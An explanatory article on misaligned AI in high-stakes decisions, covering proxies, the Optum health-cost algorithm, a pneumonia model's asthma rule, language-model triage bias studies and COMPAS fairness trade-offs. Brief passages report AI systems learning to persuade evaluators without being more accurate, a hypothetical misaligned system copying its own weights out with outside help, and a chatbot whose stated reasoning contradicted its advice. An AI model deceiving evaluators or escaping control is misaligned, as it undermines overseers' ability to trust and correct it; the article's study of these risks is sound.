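# Why machine-learning researchers have grown concerned about misaligned AI in high-stakes decisions

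## What do "misaligned AI" and "high-stakes decision" mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI), alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its designers, its users or the people it affects want. The word also refers to research that tries to achieve this. A system is misaligned when it competently pursues something other than what people wanted from it. Since the mid-2010s, some machine-learning researchers have treated misalignment as a serious problem, while others think it is overrated or consider other dangers of AI more important. The disagreement matters in practice because software now helps decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a place in the queue for treatment.

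### How a machine-learning system comes about

Programmers write most software as explicit rules, but in machine learning they write a procedure that finds patterns in examples. A company that wants software to sort job applications, for example, first collects data. This might be several thousand old applications, each labeled with an outcome, such as whether the person was still at the company after two years. The company then picks an objective, the quantity that training will make as large or as small as possible. Here it could be the gap between the system's predictions and the actual outcomes, which training would minimize.

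Training gradually closes that gap. The system contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an application into a prediction. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Suppose the system gives one applicant a 0.9 chance of staying, but the records show that she left, which counts as 0. The error is commonly scored by squaring the difference, which gives 0.81. The training procedure calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. After a small adjustment, the prediction might be 0.8 and the error 0.64. Over many passes through the examples, the average error falls. The company then stops training and runs the system on new applications, assuming that the new applicants resemble the old ones.

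The company wanted good employees, but that goal appears nowhere in this procedure. Training pushed the system towards predicting a column of numbers recording who stayed, using any pattern in the data that helped. If people stayed because one manager looked after graduates of his own university, then the name of that university helps predict who stayed.

Developers make chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT by the same process, but on a far larger scale and in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes these stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the usual objective is to predict the next word or piece of a word. Post-training adds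 other objectives. Developers show the model examples from a particular field, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer or that a program can check, such as the solution to a sum. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access. Developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour.

### The vocabulary of going wrong

Nobody can directly measure how good an employee is or how helpful an answer is, so developers use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. Schools do the same when they use exam marks to measure learning.

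A proxy can be good enough for years, but problems start with *misspecification*, an error in stating the objective that makes scoring well on it different from doing what people wanted. For example, a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish will soon find some of them hanging up on difficult customers. AI researchers use the term *reward hacking* for scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues cite an example from an experiment in which people gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, although the answers were no more accurate than before.

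*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the cases it handles in use. For example, a car's lane camera trained on dry roads encounters this shift on the first day of snow. Often the system stops working well. But sometimes it remains capable and turns out to have learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained a game-playing program to collect a coin that was always in the same place, then moved the coin. The program ignored the coin and went to the old spot. The objective was stated correctly, since the reward was for getting the coin. But during training, going to that place had earned the same score, and the program learned to do that instead. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

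*Bias* means systematic differences in errors or treatment between groups of people that the purpose of the decision cannot justify. A voice assistant that mishears one regional accent far more often than another is biased, but a screening programme that invites older people more often because they fall ill more often is not. Bias can come from too little data as well as from a bad proxy, so it is not the same as misalignment.

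An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step direction. Asked to arrange a weekend away, it searches for trains, compares hotels, fills in the forms and pays. An agent can act on its own mistake, for example by paying for the wrong hotel, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person acts on it.

Whether a system is *aligned* also depends on whose wishes count. A navigation app that picks the route a driver would want is aligned with the driver, but may not be aligned with the residents of the quiet street it sends traffic through. The *International AI Safety Report* defines alignment in terms of human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice among these groups hardly matters for a holiday booking, but it matters a great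 deal for a system that an employer buys and job applicants have to face.

### Three kinds of failure

A hospital might buy a system to decide which patients a specialist should see first. The system could go wrong in three ways, and only the third is misalignment. First, it may lack the ability and misread the notes, putting a patient with a heart condition at the bottom of the list. Second, someone may use it for a bad purpose. A manager could set it to find patients whose treatment will be expensive, so as to keep them waiting, and it would find them accurately. Third, it may competently pursue the wrong goal. The hospital wanted the sickest patients seen first, but the system ranks them by expected cost, which it predicts very well. A real health-care algorithm did much the same when it used medical spending in place of illness.

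The best reason to distinguish mistakes, misuse and misalignment is that their remedies differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sorts dangers this way. It recommends more capable systems, testing and gradual release to prevent mistakes, and security, access restrictions and monitoring of users to prevent misuse. For misalignment, it recommends better oversight during training and, in case that fails, controls that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. It also names a fourth area, structural risks, where harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, and no single one is at fault. It treats the areas as overlapping, since a misaligned system might, for example, enlist a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company.

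Making a system more capable can correct failures caused by a lack of ability, but it does not correct misalignment and may make it worse. Early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them. Alignment also does not prevent misuse, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants will do so for a bad user too. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems with general, human-like intelligence, poses catastrophic risks, but that aligned AGI also carries a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They add that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse.

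Researchers define misalignment differently. Shah and colleagues reserve the word for cases where the system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent, though they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the system has learned as a kind of instinct. They would probably still classify the hospital's cost predictor as a mistake, because nothing in it represents illness. Under the wider definition given at the start, it is clearly misaligned. Two researchers who both say they worry about misalignment may therefore have different systems in mind, such as a simple scoring tool already in use and a deceptive agent that may exist in a few years.

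### Which decisions count as high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, livelihood or safety, or that is hard to reverse. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a concrete list. It sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, and *Annex III* names eight areas in which particular uses count as high-risk.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
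|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by face or other bodily features; emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital networks |
| Education | Deciding admissions; evaluating students' work; spotting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Targeting job advertisements; filtering applications; promotion, dismissal and monitoring of staff |
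| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scores; life and health insurance prices; emergency calls and patient triage |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend; judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and borders | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges interpret facts and apply the law; influencing how people vote |

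The classification depends on how a system is used. The same language model may write a harmless birthday poem and also filter job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives a reason for singling out uses like job screening: it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a person turned down for a job or a benefit may be unable to tell whether the treatment was fair.

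Annex III covers little of medicine beyond emergency triage, so medical AI mostly comes under the law by a second route. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law already covers and that needs an outside body's approval before sale. Many medical devices fit that description. Annex III lists no military uses, but "high-stakes decision" here includes choosing a target in war, which is high-stakes by any ordinary standard.

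The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' note of 20 November, confirms both dates and warns companies not to count on another extension. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

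### How far people have handed such decisions over

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that reported use in the United States ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. They also found that AI systems diagnosed more accurately than physicians in some simulated settings but, on the evidence up to December 2025, were not reliable enough for real clinics.

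AI agents have widened the range of tasks people can delegate. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that in 2026 some users began setting up agents that compare insurance plans, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. It also quotes David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with AI's risks to society, as saying that people increasingly delegate to AI even "life-or-death decisions like who to kill in a war". He offers no figures and campaigns for a halt to AI development, so his statement is better evidence of concern than of how much people delegate. The best evidence of delegation in public services is indirect. The EU's July 2026 regulation widened the permission to process sensitive personal data in order to detect bias, and it gave as an example the scoring tools that assess applications for public permits and licences.

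These adoption figures don't measure how many decisions AI makes. Even if a fifth of an industry uses AI, we don't know how many applicants a machine rejected before any person read their letters. It is also hard to separate advice from decisions. An official who signs whatever the system recommends has in effect delegated the decision to it. Psychologists call the habit of trusting automated output without enough scrutiny automation bias. It is safe to conclude that delegation is real and spreading, but its extent in hiring, medicine, welfare and war remains poorly measured.

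### Who the "AI researchers" are

News reports about researchers' fears tend to draw on three groups of people. The broadest is authors at the main machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, where much of the field's work appears. Most of them study something other than safety. Surveys that invite these authors can provide some evidence about the field as a whole, if the people who respond resemble those who don't.

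Safety staff at AI companies are a much smaller group. The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. These staff know the newest systems first-hand, but they often took the job because they already thought the danger was serious, and their employers have a commercial interest in what the public believes. Some cynics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to encourage rules that would hamper new competitors.

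In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, signed a public letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. The signatures show who was willing to back that particular text, but not what share of their colleagues agreed, because nobody knows how many read it and declined to sign.

Some people belong to all three groups, but combining the groups is misleading. Suppose that 20% of conference authors and 90% of safety staff call misalignment a grave risk, and that nobody changes their mind. A poll of 900 authors and 100 safety staff would find 27% concerned, and a later poll of 500 and 500 would find 55%. Concern would seem to have doubled, when only the mix of respondents had changed. Headlines can also blur whose view is being reported, on a smaller scale. The summary above the *Los Angeles Times* article attributed Hubinger's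 personal estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed his "next decade" to "this decade".

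## How can a system do its task well and still decide wrongly?

Some of the best-documented cases of misalignment come from medicine, where researchers can compare a system's predictions with what later happened to the patients. In these cases the software accurately predicted one thing, but the decision required predicting something else.

### Ranking people by a proxy

Many decision systems share a simple design. The system predicts a number for each person and sorts people by it, and those at the top get something scarce, such as a job interview or a nurse's time. The number is usually a proxy for what people really need or deserve. If need, proxy and prediction are all on the same scale, the system's error splits into two parts:

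need − prediction = (need − proxy) + (proxy − prediction)

Training brings a system's predictions closer to the proxy, but even perfect predictions would leave the gap between the proxy and the actual need unchanged.

Suppose a hospital offers extra care to patients whose predicted spending is at least $10,000 a year, because sicker people usually cost more to treat. Each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending a year in group A, but only $1,400 in group B, where patients receive 30% less care for the same illness. Group B patients therefore need about 43% more illnesses to reach the threshold. A group A patient with five illnesses qualifies at $10,000, while a group B patient with six is refused at $8,400.

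More accurate cost predictions can even make the ranking of patients worse. Two patients might each have five illnesses, but one lives an hour from the nearest clinic, goes less often and costs $7,000 a year instead of $10,000. A crude model that counts only illnesses predicts $8,500 for both and correctly ranks them equally. If the developers add distance from the clinic, the model predicts $7,000 and $10,000. Its errors about cost fall from $1,500 to zero, but the patient who lives far away now ranks below the other. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* investigates how the choice of inputs affects which patients a real tool of this kind selects.

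Sick people cost more to treat on average, so a hospital that ranked patients by spending would still find more of them than one that chose patients at random.

### An algorithm that predicted spending

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), found such a gap in software that US hospitals were already using to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Healthcare Finance News named the maker as Optum, a health-services company. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

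The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

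Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records and later costs. The scores looked fair when compared with costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses could not fully explain the gap.

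Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other barriers to care, such as transport, work, child care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' prejudices. A system that predicted these costs accurately was bound to rank Black patients below equally sick white patients.

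To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure depends on hindsight, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to an algorithm in advance.

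A second experiment better shows what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three new predictors on the same hospital's data, changing only the label, the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict. They then looked at the patients in the top 3% of each predictor's ranking.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
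|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected. The selected patients also had more illness and lower spending, so the choice of label depends on what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, because one aim of these programmes is to save money. The original algorithm was closer to being aligned with those who pay for care than with patients.

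The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the two teams changed only the label, from cost to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The true improvement may be smaller, because people who see doctors less often probably have fewer of their illnesses on record. A count of recorded conditions is therefore also a proxy, with some of the same weakness as cost.

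Obermeyer and colleagues expect the same fault elsewhere. Hiring software often learns from managers' ratings, which carry the managers' prejudices, and policing software learns from recorded crime, which partly reflects where the police look.

### A pneumonia model that learned from past treatment

An accurate system can also mislead even when its labels are correct. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

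In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of patients with asthma would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, compared with 10% of other patients. A model trained on the records learns the 5% and classes patients with asthma as safe to send home, where 20% would die. More records would not help, because the additional patients with asthma would also have had intensive care.

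Here the label was correct, since a model of the risk of death should predict death. But the records showed who died after the usual treatment, while the hospital needed to know who would die without it. This is a distribution shift that the hospital itself would cause by acting on the predictions. It is also harder to fix. The health-care algorithm's developers could pick a better label from data they already had, but no pneumonia record contained the information the hospital needed. To collect it, doctors would have had to withhold intensive care from some asthma patients, and Caruana and colleagues point out that such experiments are usually unethical.

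In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know how patients fare under the care they normally get, and the model predicts that well.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which spread a learned pattern over many weights, where it is hard to read. On one set of records, they had an 86% chance of giving a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The figure was 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature of a patient one weight. The project chose logistic regression anyway. The logistic regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could correct that by changing a single weight. They could have corrected it in the neural networks too, but they had no way of knowing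 what other dangerous patterns the networks contained.

Their caution was justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer readable model on 9,847 of the old cases and tested it on another 4,352. The model, which draws a separate risk graph for each feature and adds up the results, was slightly more accurate than logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two patterns the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The neural networks never went into use, so this case shows a hazard but doesn't show that patients were harmed.

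### Language models in clinical decisions

Anyone with access to the health-care algorithm could look up its label, but large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have no label for how urgently a patient needs help. Researchers therefore mostly have to test them by examining their answers. In a common test, researchers give a model the same medical case several times and change only the description of the patient.

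Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test in which the New York hospital group's researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models suggested CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients with identical symptoms. Some models also recommended mental health evaluations because of a patient's background, without a medical reason.

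Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested whether a patient's gender affects how models rate the urgency of a case. They took 9,346 emergency visits from a Boston hospital's records, made a copy of each with the patient's gender and first name swapped, and asked five models to rate both versions on the five-level scale that US emergency departments use. The two ratings differed in 9.9% of pairs for the steadiest model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano, and in 43.8% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super. DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated the urgency of women's cases 2.15 times as often as men's, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash 1.34 times as often. Nemotron underrated men's and women's cases almost equally often, men's slightly more.

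Some of these changes have nothing to do with gender, because language models pick their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs on the same case. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

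They also showed that the share of changed answers is a poor measure of bias. For a yes-or-no decision, the expected share is the model's average rate of disagreement with itself plus the square of the real difference between the groups. Suppose a model recommends a strong painkiller in 50% of runs for a man and 40% for a woman. Two runs for the man disagree 50% of the time and two runs for the woman 48%, which averages 49%. One run for each disagrees 50% of the time, so a ten-point difference in treatment adds only one point. Counting which patient comes off worse is more informative. By that standard, the result for DeepSeek is good evidence of bias against women, while much of Nemotron's 43.8% may be noise. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) instead reduced the noise by switching off random sampling.

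In a more recent study, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management*, Young and Matthews (2026) found almost no evidence of bias. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 cases of patients in pain. They varied race and sex, sometimes stating them and sometimes only implying them through a name, in case the models were careful only about explicit labels. About 70 of the 1,386 comparisons should look significant by chance, and after a correction for this, none did. The models' pain ratings for different groups were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid prescriptions were less precise, and the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The researchers used a single style of question, and no clinician reviewed the six cases they wrote themselves.

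The age of the models may explain part of the disagreement. According to Young and Matthews, an earlier study using the same 50 clinician-written cases found significant differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came out before developers routinely trained models on human feedback. The results also depend on the type of decision and the patient characteristic. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency triage in which models made harmful changes for patients who were homeless or had a psychiatric history, but not on account of race, language or insurance. This evidence doesn't support a general claim that language models are biased in medicine, or that they are unbiased.

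A system can also treat all patients equally and still treat them wrongly. In the pain study, the gap between models was much larger than any gap between patients. The same white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of answers from one configuration and 93% from another, although the clinical expert's reference answer was the low dose in every case. Testing a system by changing the patient's description can't reveal a fault that affects everyone alike. It would also have missed the fault in the health-care algorithm, which never received the patient's race, so changing the race would have left every score the same.

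In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in a product that, according to OpenAI, about 40 million people were using every day. They wrote 60 cases, varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways and compared the 960 answers with the judgement of three doctors. Race and gender had no significant effect, though the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one. But in 52% of the emergencies, the system advised less urgent care than the patient needed. In borderline cases, the advice also shifted when family or friends played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care.

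That 52% may partly reflect the test's format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the system had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. It is also unclear whether these errors are misalignment, since some could come from a lack of medical skill.

### Are these just ordinary engineering mistakes?

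A sceptic could say that none of this needs a special name, because someone set the wrong requirement, someone else noticed, and the repair was simple. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call biased labels fixable, and they needed no new statistical technique to remove most of the problem. The health-care algorithm also learned to predict the numbers it was given, rather than exploiting a loophole as game-playing programs sometimes do in reward hacking.

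The sceptic is right about the cause and the fix, but this kind of mistake is harder to detect than most engineering mistakes. Engineers normally find faults by testing a product against its specification, and the health-care algorithm met its specification. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. The industry's test therefore used the same proxy as the algorithm, so a better score could not reveal the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would also have passed a conventional check of the measure's validity, since cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

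Similarly, in the gender study, DeepSeek's urgency ratings matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for men and women, so a hospital that ran only this check would have found little wrong. The bias against women appeared only when the researchers compared DeepSeek's ratings of the same case with the patient described as a man and as a woman.

### Who could have noticed, and how?

The manufacturer was in the best position to catch the fault in the health-care algorithm, because it already had the data it later used to confirm the finding. A useful first step, which takes almost no effort, is to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, as *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* recommends. A fuller check is to train the system on several labels and compare which patients each version ranks highest. *Detecting,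 Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a tool meant to detect a distorted label from a small sample, and tests it on the health-cost case with 1,024 patients. These comparisons work only if someone has recorded a better measure than the one in use.

Hospitals could also have compared how ill Black and white patients were at the same score, since they had the scores, the patients' race and the laboratory results. But this was nobody's routine job, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is still no agreed quantitative method for regularly checking whether models in use are biased.

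Doctors had the final say over many enrolments but corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%. Doctors see patients one at a time, but a difference between groups shows up only in averages. Patients below the 55th percentile never came up for review. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that clinicians may not have known that a low score could result from past undertreatment.

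The asthma rule was much easier to catch because it looks absurd to anyone with medical training. But someone had to be able to read it, and a language model contains no list of rules to read. It can write out its reasons, but these don't always match its advice. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that in one of the ChatGPT Health cases, the system's explanation correctly identified early signs of respiratory failure in a patient with asthma, but the system still advised the patient to wait.

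## Why could better programming not settle the dispute over criminal risk scores?

The developers of the health-care algorithm could remove most of its fault by training it on a different label, but better programming could not settle a dispute over a risk score used in American criminal courts. The two sides meant different things by "fair", and researchers soon proved that a score can almost never meet both definitions at once.

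### One score, two verdicts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that it had assessed over one million people since 1998. The scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, Northpointe disclosed that education and employment count towards the score but kept the exact calculation secret.

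Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the scores of everyone assessed there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who reoffended. The reporters counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period in Northpointe's guide, and treated a medium or high score as a flag. These are the results for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants with two years of records.

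| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested within two years (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share the tool had flagged (the false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share the tool had not flagged | 28% | 48% |
| Of those flagged, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants got a low score more often.

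Northpointe replied with the figures in the bottom row. Flags were nearly as accurate for one group as for the other, since about six in ten flagged people went on to reoffend whatever their race. Other critics of ProPublica checked the individual scores and found that a given score went with a similar risk for Black and white defendants, though the match was not exact. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a reanalysis of the COMPAS data, found no racial difference in rearrest within risk groups over short periods, but it did find one in the low-risk group after about nine months.

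Both sides had calculated correctly, but ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its data, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later traced. The mistake raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the first and last rows of the table are too high. It had little effect on the false positive rates, and correcting it would not have ended the argument.

### The arithmetic behind the disagreement

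Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used only counting to show that the gap in false positives followed from the property Northpointe was defending.

Take a group of N people, and let p be its base rate, the share who reoffend. Let FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of reoffenders the tool misses. The tool then correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. For each person flagged correctly, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people flagged wrongly. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three right ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

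FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are the same for both groups but the first is not, so their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people a tool flags reoffend (its PPV), and the tool misses 40% of those who reoffend (its FNR). In group A, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, it must also flag 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In group B, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of 17.1%. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though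 the tool's PPV and FNR are the same for both groups.

A designer who dislikes this result can equalise the false positive rates, but one of the other measures then has to differ between the groups. In each row below, two of the three measures are equal between the groups.

| What the designer keeps equal | What becomes unequal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV (60%) and FNR (40%) | False positive rate | 40% | 17.1% |
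| FPR (40%) and FNR (40%) | PPV | 60% | 39.1% |
| PPV (60%) and FPR (17.1%) | FNR | 74.3% | 40% |

In the second row, a flag is right 60% of the time for group A but only 39% of the time for group B, so a judge who treats all flags alike will be too hard on group B. In the third, the tool misses 371 of group A's 500 reoffenders instead of 200, which exposes more people to crime. Victims often live near offenders, so most of those people may also belong to group A.

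### A theorem about scores in general

Chouldechova's formula concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
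- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly who will reoffend or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

A few lines of algebra show why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Call the average score of its reoffenders y and that of everyone else x. The group's overall average is then py + (1 − p)x, and setting this equal to p gives

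p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0, y is 1, and the right-hand side is undefined.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when one of the two exceptions nearly holds. COMPAS was far from perfect prediction, classifying about 65% of defendants correctly. Better code would not have helped, because the theorem already assumes that the scorer knows the exact reoffending rate for every combination of recorded characteristics. The theorem also applies to any method of assigning scores, including a panel of experienced judges.

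### Someone has to choose

A programmer can build a tool for any row of the second table, but has no technical reason to prefer one row over another. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way to resolve the conflict.

There are good arguments for both sides' standards. The case for calibration is that if a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and 40% for another, judges would have a reason to consider a defendant's race when reading it, which most people do not want. Supporters of equal false positive rates can reply that people who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve a high score, and it is hard to tell them that their group's higher false positive rate is fair because the flags are accurate on average.

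The harm done by a false positive depends on what officials do with high scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives defendants flagged as high-risk a longer sentence. The average difference in sentence between two groups is then the extra time multiplied by the difference in how often the tool flags them. If a flag added ten months, Black defendants in Broward County who were not going to reoffend would have served about two months more, on average, than white defendants who were not. If officials instead used high scores to offer people drug treatment or help finding work, a false positive would do much less harm and might even be welcome.

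Even setting the cut-off between "low" and "medium" risk requires a value judgement, because whoever sets it implicitly decides how bad it is to miss a reoffender compared with wrongly flagging someone. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad.

People broadly agreed on the goal that the health-care algorithm missed, but they disagreed about the goal for COMPAS, so no objective could have been aligned with everyone's wishes.

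### Rearrest is not the same as crime

All the figures so far use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, but many crimes go unsolved, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. Suppose that half the people in each of groups A and B commit another crime, but police catch every offender in A and only three in five in B. The arrest records will show base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the worked example, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A tool trained on those records would give group B scores that are too low, and no fairness check that used the same records would detect the error.

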